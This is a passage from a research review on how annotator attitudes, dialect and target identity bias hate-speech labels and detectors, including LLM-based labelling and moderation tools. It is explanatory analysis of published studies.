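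Goyal and colleagues trained a classifier on each pool's labels, and no pool's labels produced the best classifier on every test. They scored the classifiers by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. On HateCheck, a published set of test cases, the LGBTQ pool's classifier scored 0.79, the control pool's 0.75 and the African American pool's 0.71. On ordinary news comments, the LGBTQ pool's classifier scored lowest, at 0.87, and the African American pool's scored highest, at 0.91. The reference labels came from annotators who were not selected by identity, so a classifier may lose marks for learning to recognise what members of the target group notice.

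### Beliefs about race

Two people of the same race can hold opposite views about racism. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) measured those views directly. They asked 641 Americans how offensive and how racist they found 15 posts: five anti-Black, five in African American English and five containing swearing. Participants then completed questionnaires on their attitudes, including one on racist beliefs, which measures resentment of minorities and denial that racial inequality exists.

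Participants' attitudes predicted how offensive they found anti-Black posts much better than their race did. Offensiveness ratings tended to be lower among participants with more racist beliefs (correlation of −0.51) or more conservative politics (−0.37), and higher among those who believed more strongly that hate speech does harm (0.45). Black participants gave an average offensiveness rating of 3.85 out of 5 and white participants 3.59, a gap of 0.30 standard deviations. The two groups did not differ significantly in their ratings of whether the posts were racist.

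The correlation with racist beliefs is partly circular. One of the five posts claims that anti-Black racism "isn't that big of a deal", which is close to what the questionnaire measures. Someone who agrees with that claim is unlikely to rate it as racist. A second experiment, in which 173 people rated 571 more varied posts, found a weaker version of the same pattern.

The posts in African American English offer a better test of prejudice, because the five used in the first experiment contain nothing hostile. One is advice to cut people off to make room for somebody more helpful. Yet participants with more racist beliefs were slightly more likely to call these posts racist. The correlation was only 0.09, but it was in the opposite direction from the result for anti-Black posts, so these participants weren't just strict or lenient about everything. Sap and colleagues suspect that these participants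 associated the dialect with Black speakers. In the second experiment, conservatives rated posts in the dialect as more offensive and more racist, and the gap was especially large for posts with the -a form of the n-word.

Black and white participants did not differ significantly on posts in African American English. This suggests that hiring Black annotators may not stop the over-flagging of the dialect. But only about 80 of the 641 participants were Black, too few to rule out a modest difference, and not all Black Americans speak the dialect or approve of it.

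Sap and colleagues also compared the ratings with Perspective's scores. For anti-Black posts, the scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people high in racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of people low in them. A difference in this direction would be a problem for a moderation tool, but this one just missed the usual threshold for significance, and the researchers call the analysis a pilot.

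### Stereotypes of the target

Annotators also have opinions about the groups that hate-speech labels are meant to protect. Psychologists often describe stereotypes in terms of warmth (how friendly and trustworthy a group seems) and competence (how capable it seems). In three studies, Davani, Atari and colleagues traced these two dimensions from individual annotators to a finished classifier (*Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes*, 2023).

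In the first study, 857 American adults rated a typical member of each of eight groups, including immigrants, Jews, communists and women, for warmth (friendliness, helpfulness and peacefulness) and competence (intelligence). They then labelled 56 posts from Gab, a social network, on which trained annotators had disagreed. For each extra point of competence on a scale of 1 to 8, participants gave 3% more hate labels to posts about that group, or about 23% more from the bottom of the scale to the top. Participants who rated a group as more competent also disagreed less with other participants. Warmth had no significant effect on either the number of hate labels or the level of disagreement.

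Davani and colleagues think people ignore attacks on groups they consider incompetent. That fits the data, but so do other explanations. Someone who thinks immigrants are intelligent may also have immigrant friends, or vote differently, and either could affect the labels.

The second study used 27,665 Gab posts labelled by 18 trained annotators. Davani and colleagues did not have these annotators' own opinions of the groups, so they estimated society's stereotypes from word vectors, lists of numbers that are similar for words used in similar contexts. A group counted as competent if its name's vector was close to those of words about competence. Annotators again disagreed less over posts about "competent" groups, and this time also over posts about "warm" groups. But a majority was now less likely to label posts about competent groups as hate, the reverse of the first study.

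Davani and colleagues offer two explanations for the reversal. The first is that the trained annotators were mostly young, educated and liberal, and their training had stressed the harm that hate speech does to marginalised groups. The second is that the posts differed. The first study used seven posts for each group, whereas the second used Gab posts without balancing them by group, and Gab's users may attack some groups more often. If so, the extra hate labels are correct and reflect Gab's content rather than the annotators. Because the two studies differed in their annotators, posts and measure of stereotypes, we cannot choose between the explanations.

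In their third study, Davani and colleagues trained three kinds of classifier on the Gab labels, 100 times each, and counted errors on posts that mentioned a group. All three produced more false positives for groups with low warmth and competence scores. In BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, a one-point rise in competence went with about 20% fewer false positives, and a one-point rise in warmth with about 8% fewer. The researchers do not explain the size of a point, but it can't be the same as in the second study, where no group's score exceeded 0.22. BERT and the simplest classifier missed more hate speech when the post mentioned a group with a lower competence score, while RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, missed less.

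The classifiers performed poorly, with F1 scores between 35% and 48%, and some groups hardly appeared in the data. "Non-binary" came up 13 times across 100 rounds of testing, roughly what a single post would produce. The pattern of false positives is still worth taking seriously because it appeared in all three classifiers. The pattern doesn't show that annotators' stereotypes caused the errors, since a classifier can learn to flag a group's name just because the name appears often in posts that really are hateful.

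### Which words divide annotators

To find what wording annotators of different races might disagree about, Ostrowicki and Plisiecki (2026), in *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD*, analysed the Berkeley comments that target people of colour. They converted each comment into an average of its word vectors and used regression to find the direction in which the hate score rises fastest. Words that lie in this direction are, in effect, the vocabulary of hateful comments. They then tested whether the direction differs between white annotators and annotators of colour.

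Ostrowicki and Plisiecki found that white annotators and annotators of colour mostly shared the same scoring pattern. Both groups tended to give high scores to slurs, calls for killing and comparisons with vermin, and low scores to praise for Black artists and thoughtful discussion of race. The racial difference was statistically significant but explained only 1.9% of the variation left over after the shared pattern, or about 0.65% of all variation. White annotators' scores seemed more closely tied to explicit words such as "attack" and "kill", to diseases, and to talk of racism itself, while those of annotators of colour seemed more closely tied to emotional commentary on race and to Spanish words such as "barrio". When the researchers repeated the analysis with other word vectors, the overall difference remained but the words associated with it changed. They recommend treating the word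 lists as ideas for further research.

A more basic problem is that the outcome analysed appears to be the hatefulness score from the item response model, which has one value per comment and already adjusts for how severely each annotator rates. If so, everyone who labelled a comment is assigned the same score, and the analysis cannot detect two people judging the same words differently. It could still find a racial difference, because the two groups labelled partly different comments and may have disagreed about which ones targeted people of colour. Repeating the analysis with each annotator's own ratings would show whether the groups judge the same words differently.

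Other evidence about wording is thin but more direct. *Variationist* (2024), a software tool for comparing texts, shows that in the Berkeley data one term aimed at Black people is less closely tied to a hateful label when the annotator is Black than when the annotator is white, Asian or Native American. This is consistent with Black annotators more often recognising harmless uses. *Who and What?* (2026) examines POPQUORN, another dataset with detailed information about its annotators, and finds that hateful words have little effect on younger annotators' ratings of offensiveness, but a larger effect the older the annotator is.

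### How much demographics explain

An annotator's demographics reveal little about their labels, so a sceptic can fairly ask whether the annotator's identity matters. In the first experiment by Sap and colleagues, participants' racist beliefs account for about 26% of the variation in how offensive they found anti-Black posts (the square of the correlation), while the gap between Black and white participants accounts for about 1%. Sachdeva and colleagues found that Black annotators agreed with one another about as much as the whole pool did, and so did white annotators. If race were a main source of disagreement, agreement should have been higher within each group.

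Even the average differences between groups depend on how the data are analysed. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023), which introduced the POPQUORN dataset, reported that Black participants rated the same comments as significantly more offensive than every other racial group did. *Who and What?* reanalysed the dataset, accounting for the comments' wording, and found that no annotator characteristic had a reliable effect by itself. Individual differences may matter more. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* found that people with different personalities used the same rating questions in different ways. According to *D3CODE* (2024), Orlikowski and colleagues modelled annotators as groups and then argued against doing so.

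The sceptic is right that an annotator's race or gender is a poor guide to how they will label a particular post. Asking about their views would probably be more informative. But the small share of variation in labels that race and gender explain is weaker evidence against group differences than it seems, for several reasons.

The share of variation that race explains depends partly on the size of the group, so a small minority can account for little of the variation even if its members judge quite differently. Only 13% of the participants in that experiment by Sap and colleagues were Black. If half had been Black, the same gap between the races would have accounted for about 2% of the variation instead of 1%.

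Averages over many posts also hide effects that depend on the post. Goyal and colleagues found pools that disagreed in both directions, and *Who and What?* found that age had an effect in combination with hateful words but not alone. A model that estimates only whether Black annotators are harsher overall would miss a group that is harsher about insinuations and more lenient about its own slang.

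A majority vote among many annotators tends to cancel out individual quirks, but not a difference shared by a group. Suppose 60% of one group and 50% of another would call a certain post hateful. If the groups are the same size, membership explains only 1% of the variation in individual labels. But a majority of 25 annotators drawn from the first group would call the post hateful about 85% of the time, compared with 50% for the second group. With the usual three annotators, the figures are 65% and 50%, so the choice of group still matters, but less than which three people happen to get the post.

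## How differences in labels become differences in detectors

A classifier learns from labelled posts which words tend to go with which labels. If the annotators judged one group's way of speaking harshly, the classifier will reproduce that harshness whenever it scores posts written that way.

### How a classifier learns to suspect a dialect

Suppose a training set has 1,000 posts labelled hateful and 1,000 labelled harmless. The word "finna", which means "about to" in African American English (AAE), appears in 40 of the hateful posts and 10 of the harmless ones. A simple classifier that weighs each word separately will multiply a post's odds of being hateful by four if it contains "finna". If the rest of a post gives it a 20% chance of being hateful (odds of 1 to 4), adding "finna" raises the chance to 50%.

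This imbalance could have arisen in two ways. Annotators may have misread harmless posts as hateful. Or every label may be right, but the researcher's keyword search collected abusive posts by people who use the dialect and few of their ordinary ones. Better annotators would correct the misread posts but not the skewed sample. As *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) points out, a classifier can learn and amplify a false link between AAE and abuse even when the annotations are perfect.

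### African American English in two Twitter datasets

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, looked for this link in two widely used datasets. The first, by Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), has about 25,000 tweets labelled hate speech, offensive or neither. The second, by Founta and colleagues (2018), has about 100,000 tweets labelled hateful, abusive, spam or normal.

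Neither dataset records the speaker's race, so Sap and colleagues estimated each tweet's dialect from its words. They used a model that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor built in 2016 from some 60 million tweets, each matched by location with census figures for the surrounding neighbourhood. The model learned which words are typical of which population, so in effect a tweet counts as AAE if it resembles tweets sent from Black neighbourhoods, and as "white-aligned" if it resembles tweets from white ones.

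The estimated probability of AAE correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the first dataset and at about 0.35 with "abusive" in the second. Its correlation with the most serious label was much weaker, at −0.06 for "hate speech" in the first dataset and 0.14 for "hateful" in the second. When the researchers left out tweets containing the -a form of the n-word, the correlation with "hateful" fell to 0.05. Most of the association between AAE and "hateful" therefore came from one reclaimed slur, while the association with "abusive" did not depend on any single word.

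Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each dataset and tested it on tweets they had held back.

| Training data | Measure | AAE | White-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 dataset | Wrongly flagged as offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| 2017 dataset | Accuracy | 94.3% | 87.5% |
| 2018 dataset | Wrongly flagged as abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| 2018 dataset | Wrongly passed as normal | 4.2% | 30.5% |
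| 2018 dataset | Accuracy | 81.4% | 82.7% |

The first classifier was more accurate on AAE tweets than on white-aligned ones, even though it wrongly flagged 46.3% of the AAE tweets that annotators had not called offensive. These errors had little effect on overall accuracy because there were so few non-offensive AAE tweets. The classifier was wrong about only 5.7% of all AAE tweets, so the non-offensive ones can have made up at most 12% of the total. Their small number also makes the 46.3% figure less precise. But a developer who checked only accuracy would have concluded that the classifier worked especially well for AAE.

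The second classifier was also more lenient with white-aligned tweets. It treated as harmless 30.5% of those that annotators had labelled abusive, hateful or spam, compared with 4.2% of AAE tweets with the same labels.

Sap and colleagues tested whether the gap carried over to new tweets by applying the classifiers to 5.4 million tweets by survey participants who had reported their race. On average, the first classifier gave tweets by African American participants a 20.0% probability of being offensive, compared with 13.5% for tweets by white participants. On a separate collection sorted by estimated dialect, the figures were 38.7% and 18.5%.

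Perspective, which Jigsaw had also trained on crowdsourced labels, had a similar problem at the time. It gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%, though AAE speakers consider the second sentence harmless.

### Five datasets and one slur

Davidson, who had led the work on the 2017 dataset, soon found the same problem in it. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained simple classifiers on five Twitter datasets, including the two that Sap and colleagues used. They then ran the classifiers on tweets by users whose language was mostly "black-aligned" or mostly "white-aligned" according to the Blodgett model. In nine of eleven comparisons, the classifiers put black-aligned tweets into a negative category significantly more often. The classifier trained on the 2017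 dataset classified 17% of black-aligned tweets as offensive, compared with 6.5% of white-aligned ones.

The researchers attribute part of this to sampling. The 2017 dataset began with a long list of hate-related keywords, but a few words common in AAE brought in a disproportionate share of the tweets. Feminist and anti-racist activists had labelled one of the five datasets, but the classifier trained on it still classified black-aligned tweets as sexist about twice as often as white-aligned ones (2.3% against 1.2%).

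Black-aligned tweets contained the -a form of the n-word fifteen times as often as white-aligned ones, which could account for much of the gap. So Davidson and colleagues repeated the comparison using only tweets with that word. The classifier trained on the 2018 dataset labelled 91% of the black-aligned tweets and 93% of the white-aligned ones hateful. This near-equal treatment is a poor result because the researchers expected tweets with the word to be hateful more often when white people wrote them.

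The result was different for tweets containing the b-word. The same classifier labelled 7.4% of the black-aligned ones hateful, but only 2.7% of the white-aligned ones. Differences in how often the two groups use the word cannot explain that gap, though other words in the tweets might.

Neither paper could show that the labels were wrong. Sap and colleagues assumed that tweets are, on average, equally toxic across dialects. Davidson and colleagues acknowledged that abusive posts may have been more common in one of their two collections, and said that finding out would take reliable labels for both abuse and race.

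### Black men, and the trouble with guessing who wrote a tweet

Harshness towards a dialect may not affect all its speakers equally. Researchers use "intersectional" to describe groups defined by two or more identities at once, such as Black men. In *Intersectional Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Datasets*, Kim, Ortiz and colleagues (2020) looked for a difference between men and women in the 2018 dataset. They inferred race with the Blodgett model and gender with their own classifier, trained on public data about Twitter users. They also inferred political party, in case annotators were reacting to politics.

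Tweets that resembled African American speech were up to 3.7 times as likely to be labeled "abusive", and gender made little difference. But tweets that resembled the speech of African American men were up to 77% more likely to be labeled "hateful", while those that resembled the speech of African American women were only slightly more likely to get this label than tweets resembling that of white women or men. Controlling for political party did not change the pattern.

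The gender classifier was right only 69% to 73% of the time. Random mistakes would make a real difference between men and women look smaller. But the classifier guessed gender from the same words that the annotators judged, so its mistakes may not be random.

A gender classifier's errors can make men's tweets look more hateful than women's when there is no real difference. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 tweets by men and 1,000 by women, 50 in each group are hateful. The classifier labels the author's gender correctly for 70% of the harmless tweets. But it tends to label aggressive wording as male, so it assigns 64 of the 100 hateful tweets to men, regardless of who wrote them. The tweets labeled male then include 950 harmless and 64 hateful ones, while those labeled female include 950 harmless and 36 hateful ones. Tweets labeled male therefore appear 73% more likely to be hateful, even though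 the classifier's overall accuracy is 69%.

Kim and colleagues warn that the 77% figure could be sensitive to measurement error, but they think the 3.7-fold difference is too large for such error to remove easily. That is a fair argument about random error, but it is weaker against circularity, because profanity could make the Blodgett model more likely to classify a tweet as AAE and also make annotators more likely to label it abusive. Davidson and colleagues raise this possibility about their own results.

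*Analyzing Hate Speech Data along Racial, Gender and Intersectional Axes* (2022), by Maronikolakis and colleagues, extended the search to three datasets. The researchers again inferred dialect and gender from text. They wrote of "masculine" tweets rather than tweets by men, which was sensible because about a fifth of their gender assignments were wrong. They found that AAE tweets, masculine tweets and tweets that were both were disproportionately labelled hateful and offensive, but one of the datasets, HateXplain, did not fit the general pattern. Because researchers collect and label datasets differently, a result from one may not hold for another.

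Maronikolakis and colleagues also tried to repair the classifiers by balancing the groups in the training data. This narrowed the gap between masculine and feminine tweets but not the one between AAE and other tweets, probably because balancing changes how many tweets each group contributes but leaves their labels unchanged. If annotators labelled too many AAE tweets as offensive, adding more of those tweets would repeat the error.

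Survey participants in the study by Sap and colleagues reported their own race, so this evidence doesn't depend on estimates of dialect. The racial gap remained, but it was about 1.5 to 1 rather than 2 to 1. The smaller gap may mean that estimated dialect exaggerates the problem, or that many African Americans tweet in standard English. Estimated use of African American English correlated at only 0.21 with being African American, so results for the dialect are a poor guide to what happens to Black users in general.

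Detectors can also disadvantage speakers for reasons other than race. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a study by Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021), who ran tweets by prominent American drag queens through a widely used toxicity-scoring service. The service rated a significant number of the drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists. The study didn't have to guess who the speakers were, but an account's average score can't show which of its tweets the service misjudged.

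Trustworthy labels are also missing. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) comes closer to providing them, though for emotion rather than hate. The study used 875 tweets from the Los Angeles area, and only African American annotators fluent in AAE labeled those with many features of the dialect. Judged against these labels, models based on GPT and BERT wrongly detected anger in AAE tweets more often than in other tweets. Since the reference labels came from people who know the dialect, annotators' unfamiliarity with it is a less likely explanation for this gap.

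### Telling annotators the likely dialect or race

Sap and colleagues also ran an experiment, which avoids some of the problems of comparing different tweets. They sampled 1,351 tweets from the two datasets, covering both dialects and every toxicity category, and collected five judgements of each tweet in each of three conditions. Workers in the control condition saw only the tweet. Workers in the dialect condition also saw the dialect an AI system had predicted for it, with a note linking dialects to race. Workers in the race condition were told that the author was, for example, "likely Black/African American". All workers answered whether the tweet was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone.

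These are the results for AAE tweets.

| | Control | Dialect | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 110 | 143 | 81 |
| Could be offensive to anyone | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Offensive to the worker | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

The share of tweets that workers thought could offend someone fell significantly, by about 9 percentage points when they knew the dialect and 12 when they knew the race. Only knowing the race significantly changed the share that workers found offensive themselves.

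About three quarters of the workers were white. If hostility to Black speakers had produced the high rates in the control condition, telling workers that the author was Black should have raised them further. The decline suggests that many workers had not recognised the dialect or thought about its norms. Hostility may still have played a part, because people who know a study concerns race may try not to look prejudiced. In their later survey, Sap and colleagues found that annotators with more racist beliefs were slightly more likely to call AAE posts racist.

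However, besides the dialect or race, the workers read instructions that some words are usually less toxic when a minority uses them, and that the -a form of the n-word and the suffix "-ass" are harmless in AAE or from Black speakers. The race condition came with worked examples, including a Black author's complaint about phone calls that was marked as not toxic although it uses the n-word. Workers were also warned that they might get fewer tasks if their answers were "very different from what we're looking for". Some workers may have changed their minds about the tweets, and others may have given the answer the researchers seemed to want.

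A condition that named the dialect without explaining it would have separated the effect of knowing the dialect from the effect of the explanation. Sap and colleagues also do not report results for white-aligned tweets. If workers rated these as more acceptable too, they may have become more lenient in general.

The experiment by Sap and colleagues shows that annotators give fewer offensive labels when they know the dialect or race, but not how many of those changes were corrections, because it didn't compare the labels with the judgments of fluent speakers. Some of the tweets must have been offensive in any dialect, since the sample deliberately included tweets from the toxic categories. *Demoting Racial Bias* nevertheless takes the dropped labels as evidence that the original ones were incorrect.

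### When a language model does the labelling

Human labelling is expensive, so some researchers now have language models do it. Classifiers trained on these labels can pick up the models' biases, even if no human annotator misreads a post. In *Large Language Model Annotation Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Okpala and Cheng (2025) had models including GPT-4 (2023) and Llama-3 (2024) label seven hate-speech datasets, then trained classifiers on those labels. The classifiers assigned tweets in African American English (AAE) to negative categories such as hate, abuse and racism more often than tweets in standard American English. They also had a higher false positive rate on AAE tweets.

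Okpala and Cheng then tried adding the dialect to the models' prompts as a remedy. The same kind of information had seemed to make human workers more lenient, but it led the models to put AAE tweets in negative categories more often.

The difference may arise because the workers in the 2019 experiment learned that certain expressions are harmless in the dialect, whereas the effect of the dialect's name on a model depends on what the model has learned to associate with it. If AAE appeared in the training data mostly alongside discussions of slurs and toxicity, the name may raise the model's estimate of harm. Giving the models the same explanation and worked examples that the workers received would test this. Another possible reason is that the workers were trying not to appear racist.

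GPT-4 and Llama-3 are old models now, and newer ones may respond differently. But the result shows that a prompt that corrects human annotators does not necessarily correct a model that replaces them.

Labels from a newer model were also uneven, this time across target groups. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5-mini (2025) to relabel HateBench, a collection of texts written by language models about 34 identity groups. The new labels matched those of the original human annotators 86% of the time. The model's F1 score was 0.96 for texts about Christians but about 0.75 for texts about Asian people and 0.76 for those about Black people. These labels would be less reliable for training or testing a detector on some groups than on others.

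### Group names as warning signs

A classifier can learn to treat the name of a group as a sign of toxicity, just as it learned to treat "finna". Dixon and colleagues (2018), as summarised by Davidson and colleagues, found that Perspective gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man". Perspective's training comments came from discussions among Wikipedia editors, where people had often used "gay" as an insult.

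This error concerns the groups that posts mention, but it harms members of those groups as speakers. They have more reason than others to mention their group harmlessly, when they introduce themselves, talk about their families or object to abuse. A detector that reacts to the group's name will therefore flag many of their posts, even if it has no information about who wrote them.

Jin, Wanner and Koya (2024), in *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities*, isolated the effect of the target's name on detectors' scores. They filled each of 333 sentence templates from HateCheck with seven targets: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Each template therefore gave a group of seven sentences that differed only in the target. They subtracted the group's median score from each sentence's score, then averaged the differences for each target. A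 positive average means that a detector, on average, gives higher scores to sentences about that target than to otherwise identical sentences about the others.

All the detectors tested gave higher scores to sentences about gay people, Black people and Muslims, and lower scores to those about women and disabled people. The detectors included HateBERT and ToxDect-roberta, two classifiers from 2021, the "identity attack" version of Perspective, and two sizes of Llama Guard 3, a 2024 language model for content safety. ToxDect had the largest bias, 33.9 percentage points for Black people, although its developers had trained it to reduce bias from dialect and mentions of identity. The larger Llama Guard handled the names better than the smaller one.

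The templates are short and artificial, so Jin and colleagues also measured accuracy on more varied test cases written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. The table gives each detector's recall.

| Target | HateBERT | ToxDect | Perspective | Llama Guard 3 (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 59% | 25% | 62% | 83% |
| Disabled people | 61% | 23% | 55% | 93% |
| Immigrants | 76% | 36% | 58% | 79% |
| Trans people | 78% | 35% | 85% | 95% |
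| Gay people | 87% | 81% | 95% | 99% |
| Muslims | 85% | 97% | 95% | 99% |
| Black people | 86% | 96% | 97% | 98% |

Over-flagging and missed hate are closely related, because a group's name that raises every score pushes more hateful posts over the threshold, along with more harmless ones. Perspective caught 97% of hate against Black people, but 16% of the posts it flagged about them were harmless. It caught only 62% of hate against women, but only 2% of the posts it flagged about them were harmless. Even Llama Guard, a larger model, was wrong about 12% of the posts it flagged about Black people, though it was nearly always right when it flagged posts about anyone else.

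This suggests a crude repair, subtracting each target's average bias from its scores. With Perspective, this raised recall from 62% to 78% for women and from 55% to 75% for disabled people, with little loss of precision. But for Black people, recall fell from 97% to 84% while precision rose from 84% to 89%. The correction barely affected Llama Guard's results because most of its scores were already close to 0 or 1, so a small subtraction rarely changed the classification.

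Jin and colleagues also found that detectors confuse hatred with other negative emotions. The detectors often misjudged harmless posts that expressed sadness about hate speech or condemned it. Someone who complains about an insult to their own group may therefore be at a double disadvantage, because their post both names the group and sounds angry.

### Perspective and the 508 harmless posts

A more recent result looks like an extreme case of the same problem. In a September 2026 paper, Becker and colleagues re-ran HateBench and also generated a new set of texts with nine language models. They report that in the category for gay people, Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful texts and wrongly flagged 508 harmless ones, a precision of about 15%. Most of the harmless texts contain the word "gay", and one begins "Gay people are awesome". Nearly all the other detectors also did badly in this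 category.

This finding is large but calls for caution. The problem did not appear when the researchers went back to the original HateBench data, and they attribute it to the thresholds they had chosen to maximize overall F1. But each detector used the same threshold for every group. With a bad threshold, a detector would flag harmless texts about gay people more often than harmless texts about others only if the texts about gay people already scored higher, which is the bias that Jin and colleagues measured.

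Labelling errors are a less likely explanation. GPT-5-mini supplied most of the labels, and if it had labelled many hateful texts harmless, Perspective's correct flags on those texts would have counted as false positives. But in a sample of 900 texts that the researchers checked by hand, GPT-5-mini labelled 58 harmless texts hateful and only 19 hateful texts harmless.

A bigger puzzle is that Perspective reportedly flagged 595 texts about gay people, when the new dataset began with only 486 texts for each group. That was 16,524 texts across 34 groups, before the researchers removed those in which a model had refused to answer. The category may combine several groups or datasets, or the count may be wrong. Until someone resolves this, the 508 is better read as a sign that harmless mentions of gay people can still trigger detectors than as an estimate of how often they do.

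### Hate that looks different for each target

Detectors also miss hate because people attack different groups in different words. In *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity*, Yoder, Ng and colleagues (2022) combined four datasets and made a separate collection for hate speech against each of ten groups, including women, Jews, Muslims and Arabs, white people and men. Harmless posts made up 70% of each collection. The researchers trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on one collection at a time and tested it on all ten.

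The F1 score was often above 70% when the training and test posts attacked the same group, and below 40% when they attacked different ones. Some of that drop may be an artefact of how Yoder and colleagues prepared the data. They duplicated posts where a dataset had too few. If they did so before splitting the data into training and test sets, as their description implies, a classifier could have been trained on some of its test posts. This would inflate the same-group scores, but it would not explain why classifiers transferred much better between some pairs of groups than others.

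Classifiers transferred best between groups of the same kind. Hate against one religious group resembled hate against another, and the same was true of racial groups and of groups defined by gender or sexuality. Classifiers trained on racial or religious hate did especially badly on hate based on gender or sexuality, so a developer whose dataset consists mostly of racist posts can't assume that a detector trained on it will recognise misogyny.

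Yoder and colleagues also tested whether attacks on dominant groups (white people, men and Christians) are different enough to leave out of training data. Removing them did not consistently improve performance. There may be good moral reasons to exclude such attacks from the definition of hate speech, but the researchers found little technical reason to do so.

### Language models compared across targets

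Modern language models have read far more varied text than these small classifiers, but they still do not treat all targets consistently. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) gave identical sentences to seven systems: four general language models from 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3), two moderation tools from OpenAI and Mistral, and Perspective. According to the Annenberg School for Communication, each sentence combined "all" or "some", the name of a group and a hateful phrase, and some added a call for exclusion or harm. The names included neutral terms and slurs.

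The systems agreed more about attacks based on race, gender and sexual orientation than about those based on class, education or personal interests. Some of this disagreement may come from how hate speech is defined, because many policies do not treat education as a protected characteristic. Verdicts on attacks against Christians also varied widely, but definitions explain this less well because religion is a standard protected characteristic.

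Fasching and Lelkes compared moderation systems across 125 groups and found that Mistral's was the most likely to call a sentence hateful. They attribute the differences between systems largely to where each one sets the threshold between hateful and acceptable. The same attack on the same target may therefore stay up on one platform and come down on another because the two companies bought different software. Comparing the systems can reveal this inconsistency but not which system is right.

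*Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit* (Selvaganapathy and Nasim, 2026) compared language models' verdicts with a set of correct answers. Models with the usual safety training got 69.0% right, and "uncensored" versions with little of it got 64.1%. Accuracy differed greatly between target groups for both kinds of model, so neither adding nor removing safety training had closed the gap. All the models were also overconfident, so a platform can't rely on a model's stated certainty to decide which posts, or which target groups, need a human check.

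## Whether social bias causes a detector's errors

Detectors make more mistakes about some groups than others, but several causes could produce the same gap. The annotators may be prejudiced, the sample of posts may be skewed, or the language model behind the detector may have learned stereotypes during pretraining. Each cause needs a different fix. To tell them apart, researchers have to change one and hold the others fixed.

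### A causal graph from speaker to prediction

In a causal graph, an arrow from one thing to another means that changing the first would change the second. The graph for hate-speech detection links the speaker's identity, their dialect, the text, its target, the annotator, the label, the pretrained model and the detector's prediction. A pretrained model is a language model already trained on a large amount of general text. Developers usually "fine-tune" it, or train it further, on labelled posts.

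- **Speaker identity → dialect → text.** People's backgrounds influence how they write. Identity also affects the text directly, because people write about their own lives.
- **Target → text, and target → label.** The target's name often appears in the post, and annotators may have opinions about that group.
- **Text → label, and annotator → label.** Two annotators can label the same words differently.
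- **Speaker identity → label.** This arrow exists only if annotators know or guess who wrote the post.
- **Label → prediction, and pretrained model → prediction.** A detector learns from the labels on its training posts and keeps some of what the pretrained model had already learned.
- **Text → prediction.** The detector reads the post it has to judge.

If a detector takes only text as input, a speaker's identity can affect its prediction only through the text. So when such a detector flags Black speakers' harmless posts more often than other speakers', the difference must come from the wording. Prejudice can still affect how the detector treats that wording, through either the annotators' labels or the pretrained model.

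### The effect of naming the speaker

One arrow is fairly easy to test. For a fixed text x, the effect of the stated speaker on the label is

E[Y | do(S = in-group), x] − E[Y | do(S = out-group), x]

Y is 1 if an annotator labels the text hateful and 0 if not, so each E is the share of annotators who would call it hateful. S is the speaker, and "do" means the researcher decides what annotators are told about the speaker. This matters because annotators who learn a speaker's identity usually learn other things at the same time. An annotator who learns from a profile that a gay man wrote a post may also see that he was replying to a friend.

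In the QueerReclaimLex labels, this effect is about −67 percentage points, averaged over many texts. *IYKYK* reports an effect of about −30 points for the n-word. Neither figure shows how much of the effect comes from a change in what the words mean and how much comes from prejudice against the speaker. The following invented results for one text show what separating the two would involve.

| | Told the speaker is in-group | Told the speaker is out-group |
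|---|---|---|
| Annotators who read the text as friendly | 80% | 20% |
| Of those, share who label it hateful | 10% | 20% |
| Of those who read it as contemptuous, share who label it hateful | 70% | 90% |
| All annotators who label it hateful | 22% | 76% |

The total effect is −54 points. Suppose annotators judged each reading as they do for an insider, but only 20% of them read the text as friendly. The share of hateful labels would be 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 70%, or 58%. The change in reading therefore accounts for 36 of the 54 points. The other 18 points arise because annotators judge the same reading more harshly when the speaker is an outsider.

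We can't safely treat the 36 points as the effect of meaning and the 18 points as the effect of prejudice. A prejudiced annotator may read contempt into a friendly remark, so the 36 points may include prejudice. Some of the 18 points may follow from a defensible rule, such as holding people to a stricter standard when they have power over the target.

A better way to isolate prejudice is to use texts whose meaning doesn't depend on the speaker. The psychology experiment did this with human participants, who judged ordinary swear words more harshly when they came from Black customers. AlgorithmWatch tested a detector in a similar way, by changing only the writer's self-description in a comment that expressed agreement.

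Other studies also used interventions. Sap and colleagues told annotators a tweet's likely dialect or its author's likely race, but also gave the annotators instructions about particular words. Jin and colleagues changed the target's name in otherwise identical sentences. By contrast, the high rates of "abusive" labels for AAE tweets and the link between stereotypes and classifiers' false positives are correlations. None of these studies changed a pretrained model's social bias to see whether a detector's errors changed as a result.

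### Elsafoury's plan for a causal test

Fatma Elsafoury, then a doctoral student at the University of the West of Scotland, proposed such a test in 2022. Elsafoury's thesis proposal, *Darkness can not drive out darkness*, points out that researchers often claim that bias in pretrained models harms later tasks, but that the evidence is at best correlational.

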